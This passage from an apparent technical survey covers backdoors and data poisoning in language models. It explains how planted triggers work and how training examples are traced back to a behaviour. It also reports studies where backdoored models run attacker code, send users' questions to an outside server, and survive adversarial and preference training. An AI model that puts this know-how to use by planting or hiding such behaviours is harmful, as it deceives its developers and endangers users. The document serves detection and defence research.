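Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved in October that ordinary data poisoning can't do this. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if the input *x* is a trigger and 0 if it is not. The attacker prepares *m* inputs, each labelled with its value of *V*, and the label determines whether the model learns to give the planted response or a normal one. Training on these examples produces a poisoned model. Now define a test:

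*h*(*x*) = 1 if the poisoned model shows the planted behaviour on *x*, and 0 otherwise

This test makes a mistake whenever a trigger fails or an ordinary prompt sets off the behaviour by accident. If ε₁ is the failure rate on triggers and ε₀ is the accidental trigger rate, then

Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *V*(*x*)] = ε₁ Pr[*V*(*x*) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[*V*(*x*) = 0] ≤ max(ε₁, ε₀)

For the shopping assistant, the test was wrong on 6% of questions that mention a home office (ε₁) and 1.5% of other questions (ε₀). If 2% of questions mention a home office, the test is wrong on about 1.6% of all questions.

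So any training procedure that successfully plants the rule also learns it. A defender with *m* labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and get an equally good test. Therefore, if no efficient procedure can learn a rule from examples, none can plant it by poisoning.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules about lists of 16 numbers. In the simple rule, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models told triggers from other lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93%. The harder rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. On this rule, both sides scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models still scored 82 to 87% on their training examples, because they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. The two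 sides also had similar accuracy on three published attacks, whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of word choice.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples, and getting them is the main difficulty in practice. If the trigger is a mention of a home office, a retailer could find many examples in its customers' questions, but if it is a meaningless phrase known only to the attacker, a million ordinary questions may not contain it. The defender can use the poisoned model to test whether a given prompt triggers the behaviour, but still doesn't know which prompts to try.

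Kaneko tested whether a defender could get the examples from the model. An existing search method proposed likely triggers, and the defender labelled each one by running the poisoned model. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight separate strings, although those with more than two usually needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, which a real defender might not know.

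Labelling also requires the defender to recognise the behaviour. A bias like the one towards Brand A doesn't show in a single answer, so many of the labels would be wrong. In theory, the defender can compensate for random labelling errors by using more examples. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about six at an error rate of 30%.

The theorem also covers only rules that the model learns from the labels of its training examples. An attacker who publishes an altered checkpoint can edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training. Researchers have used such methods to build cryptographically protected backdoors, some of them provably undetectable. Kaneko found no known poisoning attack with that protection. This is reassuring for a company that trains its own model on data from outsiders, but not for someone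 who downloads a finished checkpoint.

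## Can a behaviour be traced to the training examples that caused it?

Unlike someone who downloads a finished checkpoint, a company that trains a model on outsiders' data has the training data. Once it knows a prompt that sets off a planted behaviour, it can look for the examples that taught the model to respond that way, a search researchers call data attribution. It could then retrain without those examples, or use them in a repair that takes less compute, such as unlearning.

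### What counts as a cause

A set of training examples caused a behaviour if the model would not show the behaviour without them. In principle, the retailer could test a single example *z* by training its assistant twice, once with *z* and once without, and comparing the results:

influence of *z* = *B*(trained on everything) − *B*(trained on everything except *z*)

Here *B* is any measure of the behaviour, such as the share of home-office questions that the assistant answers with Brand A. Training is partly random, so the retailer would have to average over several runs. For 5,000 fine-tuning examples, that would take many thousands of runs.

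Even an exact measurement of one example's effect can mislead, because the remaining poisoned examples can sustain the behaviour when that one is removed. Suppose that 250 of the 1,250 pages about home-office routers are planted pages favouring Brand A. By the earlier calculation, the model should choose Brand A about 20% of the time. Removing one planted page lowers this to 249/1,249, or 19.94%, so each page looks almost harmless, although removing all 250 would eliminate the bias. In practice, researchers rank the examples using a score that takes little compute, remove a large group from the top and retrain to see whether the behaviour has gone.

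Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that the definition also leaves open how to measure the behaviour, whether to remove an example or only change its weight in training, and whether to retrain fully or just adjust the existing model. Different choices can produce different rankings of the same examples, even when every calculation is exact.

### Searching for the words

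The simplest method is to search the training data for text that matches the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the section of the list it has to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

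According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), OLMoTrace finds the longest run of text starting at each word of the output that also appears in the training data. It then discards any run that lies inside a longer match. In an example about the singer Celine Dion, one of the matches was "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

Searching the training data for a phrase works best when the phrase is unusual. A search for "vegetative electron microscopy" would return few pages, most of them relevant, while a search for a sentence recommending Brand A might return thousands of honest reviews. A match shows only that the words were in the data, and the model might have given the same answer without them.

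Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, which uses exact matching, on code in which variables had been renamed. It did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked, because each new name broke the passage into short fragments that many files shared.

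### Following the gradients

Gradients can measure a training example's influence on a bad output without relying on shared words. An example's gradient, the slope of the model's error with respect to each weight, determines how a training step on that example changes the weights. If that step makes the bad output more likely, the example supports the behaviour.

Take a model with only two weights. The gradient of the loss on the bad output is (3, 1), and the gradient of the loss on a training example is (2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the example changes the weights by −0.01 × (2, 1), or (−0.02, −0.01). The loss on the bad output therefore changes by about

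3 × (−0.02) + 1 × (−0.01) = −0.07

This would raise the probability of the bad output from, say, 10% to 10.7%. A quicker way to estimate the drop in loss is to multiply the two gradients entry by entry, add the results, and multiply the sum by the learning rate. Here the sum is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the loss falls by about 0.07. For an example with gradient (−1, 2), the sum is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, so a step on it raises the loss on the bad output by about 0.01 and makes the behaviour slightly less likely.

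The product of the two gradients is the same in either order, so tracing can also start from the output and work back to the training examples. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards and away from the output being traced, then measure how much the loss on each training example changes.

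Large gradients can inflate the raw product. An example with gradient (20, −10) would score 50, although its gradient points in a noticeably different direction from (3, 1). Dividing the product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.99 for (2, 1) and only 0.71 for (20, −10).

A gradient taken after training can also understate the effect of an example the model has learned well, because the example's gradient shrinks as the model assigns its answer a higher probability. TracIn, a method from 2020, partly avoids this by adding up the gradient products from several checkpoints saved during training.

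### What the inverse Hessian does

A single step on one example is different from retraining, because in a full training run the other examples would pull some of the weights back. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate where the weights would settle if one example counted slightly more:

influence ≈ *g*(bad output) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(example)

Here *g* is a gradient and *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves as the weights change. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the rest of the data constrains the weights, so one more example can hardly move them, but it can move them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, accounts for this by shrinking movements in sharply curved directions relative to those in flat ones.

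Suppose the curvature in the two-weight model is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Multiplying by *H*⁻¹ then turns (2, 1) into (0.2, 1), which scores 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 1.6. It turns (−1, 2) into (−0.1, 2), which scores 3 × (−0.1) + 1 × 2 = 1.7. The example that seemed to work against the bad output now ranks slightly above the one that supported it.

Li and colleagues found a similar disagreement in an image classifier simple enough for near-exact calculations. The ranking of training examples based on one training step and the ranking based on the inverse Hessian had a correlation of only 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Each ranking correctly measured a different quantity, so a developer has to decide which quantity it wants to measure.

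For a model with 8 billion weights, the full Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large language models.

### Comparing activations

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents representation gradient tracing, which uses the activations at one layer instead of gradients over the weights. For each example, the method records the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request, and how the activations at the start of the answer would have to change to make that answer more likely. It joins the two into one list of numbers, then ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their lists and the bad output's list.

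The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. The trigger worked on more than 99% of test prompts. Of the 250 examples the method ranked highest, 99.7 to 99.9% were poisoned, depending on the model.

Methods based on weight gradients did little better than chance. The researchers scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if all the poisoned examples come first and about 0.05 here for a random order. Representation gradient tracing scored 1.000 on all three models, while the best other method scored 0.113. The weight-gradient methods may have done poorly partly because short answers tend to have larger gradients, which can distort the ranking.

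The method also needed little time and storage. In a test with Llama 2 7B, it took 22 minutes, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. When the researchers fine-tuned all of that model's weights, TracIn's gradient for a single example took up 25 gigabytes, compared with 14 kilobytes for the activation record.

This backdoor was fairly easy to trace because every poisoned prompt began with the same trigger. A method could have found the poisoned examples just by looking for prompts that resembled the test prompt. Methods that use weight gradients did better on another of the group's tests, in which 100 of 1,000 examples gave the wrong chemical symbol for silver. Several of them scored between 0.5 and 0.72, although representation gradient tracing still scored about 0.99.

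### The answer depends on what is measured

The group's 2026 study included a harder test. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. In 500 poisoned examples, a trigger appeared in a certain context and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the trigger in a different context and kept the correct answer, so searching for the trigger alone would not separate them from the poisoned examples. After training, the backdoor worked on 80.9% of the prompts meant to activate it.

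Comparing activations alone, without the gradient part of the 2025 method, put 21% of the harmless trigger examples in the top 500, about twice as many as a random choice would. TracIn could do much better, but only with the right measure of the behaviour. Each response was an explanation followed by a letter, and the poison changed only the letter, so when the researchers used the loss on the whole response, most of what they measured was unrelated to the backdoor.

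They then removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model from the same starting point:

| How the 500 examples were chosen | AUPRC | Share of the poison removed | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.105 | 11% | 80.9% |
| TracIn, using the loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 11% | 79.5% |
| TracIn, using the loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 50% | 56.3% |
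| TracIn, using the model's score for the wrong letter | 0.872 | 84% | 5.3% |
| From the researchers' own list of the poison | – | 100% | 5.0% |

This is the strongest evidence here that tracing can find a cause, because removing the examples made the behaviour go away. Accuracy on clean questions barely changed. The remaining 5% is probably ordinary error, since the model also got about 5% of normal questions wrong.

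Tracing worked without finding every poisoned example. About 80 remained in the successful run, and a closely related measure left about 125 with the same result. This fits the earlier evidence that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Results can vary a lot near that minimum, and the 56.3% in the table is an average of three runs that differed widely.

The retailer should therefore measure the probability of the words "Brand A", perhaps compared with other brands, instead of the loss on the assistant's whole answer. It would also need a question that mentions a home office, because no measure scored above 0.31 when Li and colleagues removed the trigger from the test prompts.

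Even with a suitable measure, the results depended on the method. Three other gradient methods scored no higher than 0.23 on Qwen3 8B. On Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned the backdoor less well, TracIn's best score was 0.46 and the simple comparison of activations reached 0.63. A developer can't tell in advance which method will work, so it should check the result by retraining if possible.

### Tracing insecure code

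Another approach is to have a language model search the training data for examples that do the same thing as the bad output. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, a tool that does this for code-completion models. When a user reports an insecure completion, a language model describes what makes the code unsafe. CodeTracer then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model checks each one for the same flaw.

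The researchers fine-tuned models on 80,000 clean files plus 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for one type of attack. Across eight attacks and three kinds of security flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. The attacks succeeded on 17 to 89% of the relevant prompts before the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had flagged, and on 3% or less afterwards. Tracing each reported completion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

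CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files each time. Losing so few of the 80,000 files would hardly affect training. But because only 20 files were poisoned, between about half and three quarters of the flagged files were clean, which matters if the provider wants to accuse somebody.

### Examples that never show the behaviour

Text search and CodeTracer both rely on the training examples resembling the bad output, but some harmful examples look nothing like the behaviour they cause. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, for instance, can start giving malicious advice about subjects unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients can link such behaviour to the examples that caused it.

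They collected harmful answers from each of two models that had developed this problem, then compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. With the Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With the Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the figures were 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen, so most of the connection appeared only after the models had learned the behaviour.

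In the Mistral model, at least, the ranking tends to place insecure examples above secure ones, but not reliably enough to identify individual examples. At 86.5%, an insecure example still ranks below 13.5% of the secure ones on average. In a dataset of a million examples, that could put 135,000 harmless examples ahead of it. The secure examples in this test closely matched the insecure ones, though, so ordinary data might be easier to separate. The results also depended on which model supplied the gradients. When the Qwen model processed harmful answers written by the Mistral model, the figure fell to 24.7%, so the ranking was wrong more often than right.

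A weak signal can still help a developer filter data in bulk. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a large fine-tuning dataset whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers. One type of jailbreak then succeeded 37% of the time against a small Qwen model trained on the remaining data, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset. When a language model chose which examples to remove, the rate almost didn't change (47.3%). But the gradient filter discarded nearly 190,000 examples, and nobody knows how many were harmful.

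In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.4 billion weights from scratch to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens and did not noticeably affect scores on standard benchmarks.

Searching the training data for the secret response would find nothing. Gradient similarity should work better in principle, because training on the poisoned text changed the weights in much the same way as training on the secret response would have. A developer could also have stopped this poison before training, since a standard quality filter rejected all of it. *Phantom Transfer* is more worrying here, because filters missed nearly all of its poisoned data.

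### Proving that a dataset was used

*Winter Soldier* is designed to let a dataset's owner find out whether somebody has trained a model on it. Before publishing the dataset, the owner adds poison that teaches a model to answer a secret prompt with a secret response. The owner then gives the prompt to a suspect model. The response is a random series of tokens, so a model that never saw the dataset is unlikely to predict it.

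Suppose the owner looks at the model's 20 most likely choices for each token of the response. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so each secret token has a 20/49,136 chance of being among them by luck, or about 0.04%. With 20 secret tokens in total, the probability that at least *k* appear by luck is

P = Σ C(20, *j*) × 0.0004^*j* × 0.9996^(20−*j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 20

C(20, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* tokens out of 20. Even five matches would happen by chance only about twice in 10 trillion tests. For the largest model Bouaziz and colleagues trained, the probability of doing as well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. A common test for signs of ordinary training text in a model gave a probability of about 2.5%, which would be weak grounds for an accusation.

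The owner needs to see only the model's most likely tokens, which some online services provide. However, the test can't protect a dataset that is already public, and the owner has to know how the suspect model divides text into tokens. The researchers also did not establish whether the secret would survive post-training.

### Missing data and pretraining data

All the methods for tracing an output to its source need the training data, and often nobody outside the developer has it. *ToxScreen* points out that an attacker may also have deleted the poisoned examples. Microsoft's scanner is a partial substitute, because it can get some models to reproduce their poisoned fine-tuning examples. These may reveal the trigger, but they don't show where the examples came from or how many there were.

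A company that fine-tuned someone else's model can at least narrow down the source by testing the original. If the original model already favours Brand A when a question mentions a home office, the company's own data probably isn't the cause. If only the fine-tuned version does, the company can look for the cause in its own examples.

Pretraining data is difficult because there is so much of it. Text search already works at that scale, but the gradient and activation experiments described here used only fine-tuning data. The largest was by Reddy and colleagues, who processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. At that rate, a billion documents would take about 45 days on the same chips, which a large developer could shorten by using more of them. (This also undercuts Gao and colleagues' reason for ruling out gradient methods, which was that providers don't keep the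 gradients from training. A provider that has the model and the data can compute new ones.)

That speed came from using a small model with 600 million weights and only its last four blocks of layers. It isn't clear that this shortcut would find a few hundred poisoned documents among a billion. Post-training also changes the weights after the model has learned from the poisoned documents, so gradients from the finished model may no longer reflect a document's effect. A developer that kept checkpoints from pretraining could use those instead. It could also search for related text first and compute gradients only for the results, as CodeTracer narrows 80,000 files to 500 before examining them closely.

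### Who put the examples there?

CodeTracer produces a list of files, although Gao and colleagues describe their question as "who planted the bug?" To trace a file to a person, a developer needs provenance records, which show where each item of data came from, when it arrived, which account or supplier provided it and how the developer changed it afterwards. If the developer paraphrased a web page before training, for example, the record has to link the new version to the original. A saved copy of the original page is also useful, because the page may have changed since.

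Even good records of where training data came from can identify the wrong person. If an attacker posts a comment under somebody else's article, the web address identifies the site, whose owner may not know about the comment. A programmer who published insecure code may have copied it from another project in good faith. Sometimes there is no attacker, as with OpenAI's goblins or "vegetative electron microscopy".

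The reports that start an investigation can also be false. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could invent a malicious completion to mislead CodeTracer, for instance to get a rival's files removed, and suggest that a person review reports first. The provider could also run the reported prompt on the same version of the model to check whether it produces the completion.

The retailer can remove bad examples without knowing who wrote them. But if it doesn't know which supplier the examples came from, it can't tell whether the next delivery of data will contain more bad examples.

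## Does ordinary later training remove it?

Later training on clean data has almost eliminated some backdoors but left others nearly unchanged. Almost every assistant gets a further round of training, and many companies then fine-tune the finished model again, so a developer who can't find the bad examples might hope that this training will undo their effect.

### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of this problem. They fine-tuned a model from the Claude family to have two backdoors, one that made it put security flaws into code and one that made it repeat a hostile sentence. According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

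Hubinger's team also tried adversarial training, in which a developer searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive that too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) report in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that Hubinger's team found adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the hidden behaviour.

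This could happen if the search finds only near misses. Suppose the retailer collects the ordinary router questions on which its assistant wrongly pushes Brand A, and trains the assistant to answer them properly. The assistant might then do better on the retailer's tests, with its accidental trigger rate falling from 1.5% to 0.1%, while the attack success rate stays at 94%.

*Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data between pretraining and safety training. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a real attacker could get that kind of access.

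### Why clean examples can miss a trigger

A simplified model shows what clean training can and can't change. Let *p* be the probability of the planted behaviour, and let *t* be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

Here *a* is the model's general tendency towards the behaviour, and *b* is what the trigger adds. On a clean example, the loss is −log(1 − *p*), and its slopes are

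∂L/∂*a* = *p* and ∂L/∂*b* = *pt*

If no clean example contains the trigger, *t* is always 0 and *b* never changes. Training can lower only *a*.

Lowering *a* far enough can still hide the backdoor. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests without the trigger and 95% with it, *b* is about 7.5. If later training then lowers *a* by 8, the model complies with 0.6% of triggered requests, even though *b* hasn't changed.

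In a real network the same weights serve many purposes, so clean training also disturbs *b*. Souly and colleagues measured how quickly this happens in their half-trained and nearly trained models with 6.9 billion weights, which switched to German after a trigger. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly. In one run the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. Just after poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor, but this became rare well before the backdoor weakened much, which made it harder to find by accident.

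Simple backdoors planted during fine-tuning can disappear faster. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data cut a basic backdoor's success rate to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion weights and to below 5% in one with 1 billion. The study also found that an attacker can design a backdoor to withstand this training.

### A backdoor that survived every stage

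*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) followed planted behaviours through a complete training pipeline. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. Using only clean data, they then turned each model into an agent that works on the command line, through supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's code.

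One trigger was a kind of ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that somebody would have to insert. For the largest model, averaged over three training runs, the results were:

| Trigger | What counts as success | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | At least one hit in 32 tries | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
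| Ordinary text | A single try | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | At least one hit in 32 tries | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | A single try | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% counts a prompt as a success if the agent misbehaves at least once in 32 tries. If each try has the same chance *q*, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − *q*)³²

which reaches 92.7% when *q* is only about 8%. If *q* varies between prompts, the average has to be higher than that. The score alone therefore shows that the single-try rate was at least about 8%, whereas the true figure was 50.9%.

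With the rare string as the trigger, the agent misbehaved in 1.8% of tries overall, but in roughly 17% of tries on the tenth or so of prompts where the successes were concentrated. The overall rate alone makes it look as if training had nearly removed the backdoor. Checking whether any of 32 tries succeeds is also useful, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success.

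Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. At the end of training, the poisoned models chose the right command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Without the trigger, they attempted to run the attacker's code in at most 0.06% of tries.

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective. With the ordinary-text trigger, the backdoor worked on a single try 3.8% of the time straight after pretraining and 48.7% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent, and needed the clean examples before it could act on what it had learned from the poisoned data. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the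 danger.

These figures are for the more persistent of two kinds of poisoned text. With the other kind, the 4-billion-weight models ended at 3.2% for ordinary text and 0.0% for the rare string, even over 32 tries. Later training can therefore remove most of a backdoor or leave it almost intact, depending on how the model learned it.

### Preference training that worked

In June 2026, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues reported a much more reassuring result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they almost always refused.

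The researchers then gave the models clean preference training, using either direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on such pairs. Either method brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models. In Qwen3 1.7B, the rate was 0% after DPO even when they had poisoned 4% of the refusals.

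None of the clean pairs contained the trigger, so the simplified model suggests that training lowered *a* a long way. DPO is well suited to this. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β*m*)

where *m* is how far training has shifted the log-odds towards the better answer, σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and β is a setting, here 0.1. The strength of each training step is proportional to 1 − σ(β*m*). This starts at 0.5 and is still 0.27 when *m* is 10, by which point the better answer has gained on the worse one by a factor of about 22,000. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals runs out of force much sooner, because its slope is *p*, which is only 0.01 if the model already refuses 99% of the time. This explanation is conjecture, since Sanderson and colleagues did not test why clean preference training worked.

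### Deactivated or eliminated?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training had "merely deactivated" the backdoor. In the simplified model, a deactivated backdoor has a low *a* but still a large *b*, while an eliminated one has a *b* near zero. The difference matters because a later change to the model could raise *a* again.

Their main evidence comes from runs in which they also poisoned the later stage. In Qwen3 1.7B, the backdoor reached 100% with both stages poisoned, but it reached 92.8% with poisoned preference data alone, so this result is little evidence that the earlier backdoor was still there. The reinforcement learning results are more informative. Poisoning the reward model alone had almost no effect, but the same poison had a strong effect on the larger models if they already had the fine-tuned backdoor, so the earlier backdoor must have contributed something.

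However, those models never went through the clean training that is supposed to have deactivated the backdoor. The poisoned reward reinforced the planted behaviour from the first step. The experiment therefore shows that poisoned training can maintain an active backdoor, but not that it can revive a dormant one.

In a fairer test, Sanderson and colleagues planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, applied clean DPO as an intermediate stage, and then used reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not come back in Llama 3 8B or Qwen3 8B. They describe the clean stage as a filter that largely suppressed the backdoor, after which the poisoned reward could not reactivate it. This counts against their conclusion, although one failed attempt to revive the backdoor doesn't prove that it was completely gone.

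In another experiment, they planted one trigger by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and then a different one by poisoning the preference data. A clean reward model scored the answers to harmful requests, giving lower scores to more harmful answers. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the first trigger and −5.23 with the second. The first trigger may therefore still have had a small effect after preference training that did not target it. This evidence is weak, because the model could also have learned to treat any added phrase a little like the second trigger, and each average covers only 100 prompts. When the later stage was reinforcement learning, the first trigger made no measurable difference.

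Sanderson and colleagues judged their models by the answers the models gave. Huang and colleagues looked inside an agent after training aimed at removing its backdoor, using a method that estimates which words each layer makes more likely. The agent no longer acted on the trigger, but in some layers the ten strongest words still included ones associated with recognising it. They illustrate this with one example, and they built the method using the backdoor data, which may have made such words easier to find. Even if the agent still recognised the trigger, it may not have been ready to act on it again.

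### When later training rewards the behaviour

Clean training can make a planted behaviour much more common if the behaviour helps the model score well. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning to plant a behaviour in Qwen3 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5: sending the user's question to an outside server. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of answers. Reinforcement learning on clean data then raised the rate to 40–98% on prompts like those in training and 13–30% on other prompts.

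The server gave correct answers, so the model could earn more reward by consulting it than by working alone. In one experiment with Qwen3 8B, the server's replies also promoted a brand of 3D printer. The brand then appeared in 68% of the model's answers to new printer questions, up from 7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the promotion as advertising and refused to repeat it.

The training data and reward were clean, but the attacker still needed a server that the model could reach throughout training. A second version of Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned with less poison, did not develop the habit. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to suppress planted behaviours that reduce the reward and to leave unrelated ones alone. This is reasonable, but they tested only a behaviour that increased the reward. Developers therefore can't rely on a clean test result from before reinforcement learning to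 show that the model is still clean afterwards.

### What explains the difference?

| Study | When the poison entered | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Fine-tuning | Insecure code, or a hostile sentence | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Survived, especially in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | Fine-tuning and preference training | Up to 100% success |
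| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Complying with harmful requests | The same | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining | Running an attacker's code | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | 50.9% or 1.8% per try, depending on the trigger |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Complying with harmful requests | Preference training | Near zero |
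| Lai and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Consulting an outside server | Reinforcement learning | Rose from at most 0.2% to 40–98% |

The best-supported explanation is that later training removes a behaviour when the training data contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of this. They planted four behaviours in separate models, using the same share of poisoned data, and gave all the models the same post-training. Gibberish, repeating the user's prompt and the always-on preferences survived, but compliance with harmful requests, which safety training directly opposes, did not.

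The other studies fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues and the October agent study all used preference data from the same Anthropic dataset, which favours harmless answers over harmful ones. After training on it, the models behaved safely in both studies that had planted compliance with harmful requests, but the training had almost no effect on agents that ran an attacker's code. The comparison isn't exact, because Sanderson and colleagues also trained more forcefully, with a learning rate five times as high and batches an eighth of the size.

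One complication is that Zhang and colleagues' trigger still changed how the models answered harmful requests, often making the answers incoherent. This suggests that safety training removed the harmful answers without removing the trigger's influence. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour properly. Another complication is that adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* directly contradicted the planted behaviour and still failed to remove it. None of these studies planted one backdoor and then varied only whether the later data contradicted it.

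The stage at which a backdoor was planted does not predict whether it survives later training. Backdoors from pretraining survived in the agent study, but an appendix to Souly and colleagues' paper reports that theirs did not persist through a simple form of post-training. Backdoors from fine-tuning survived in *Sleeper Agents* but not in Sanderson and colleagues' models. An early backdoor might still be harder to remove, other things being equal, but testing that would require planting the same behaviour at different stages and then applying the same later training in each case.

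Researchers have tested model size more directly. In the agent study, the single-try rate for the ordinary-text trigger ended at 0.7% in the smallest model, 10.9% in the middle-sized one and 50.9% in the largest, although all three had read the same amount of text. The researchers hypothesise that larger models retain a backdoor better, but these results don't prove it, because the larger models may have learned the backdoor better during pretraining. The middle-sized model also ended anywhere between 1.5% and 25.7% in runs that differed only in their random starting point. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size for only one behaviour, repeating the prompt. Size alone can't explain whether a model keeps a backdoor, since Sanderson and colleagues' 8-billion-weight models lost one while smaller models in the agent study kept theirs.

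Differences in measurement explain some of the apparent disagreement. For example, when 0.0005% of the training data was poisoned, the rare string worked on the agent study's largest model at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts, but on only 0.07% of single tries. Sanderson and colleagues tested 250 prompts, which is too few to rule out a low success rate. Even if none had set off the backdoor, the true rate could have been as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, and a rate of 0.5% per try would produce at least one harmful answer in 32 tries about 15% of the time. Measurement can't explain all of the disagreement, because the ordinary-text trigger worked on about half of single tries.

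The amount of post-training may also matter. Commercial developers use far more data than these experiments did, and much more varied tasks than the agent study's 200. More training might weaken a backdoor further, but it would also create more opportunities for a planted behaviour to earn reward.

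## Can the weights be edited without any further training?

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can use a formula to edit the weights directly, without further training. These formulas rely on the finding that a trigger tends to shift the model's activations in much the same direction, whatever else the prompt contains. If the model's layers can no longer shift activations in that direction, the trigger should have little effect.

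### Directions in a model's activations

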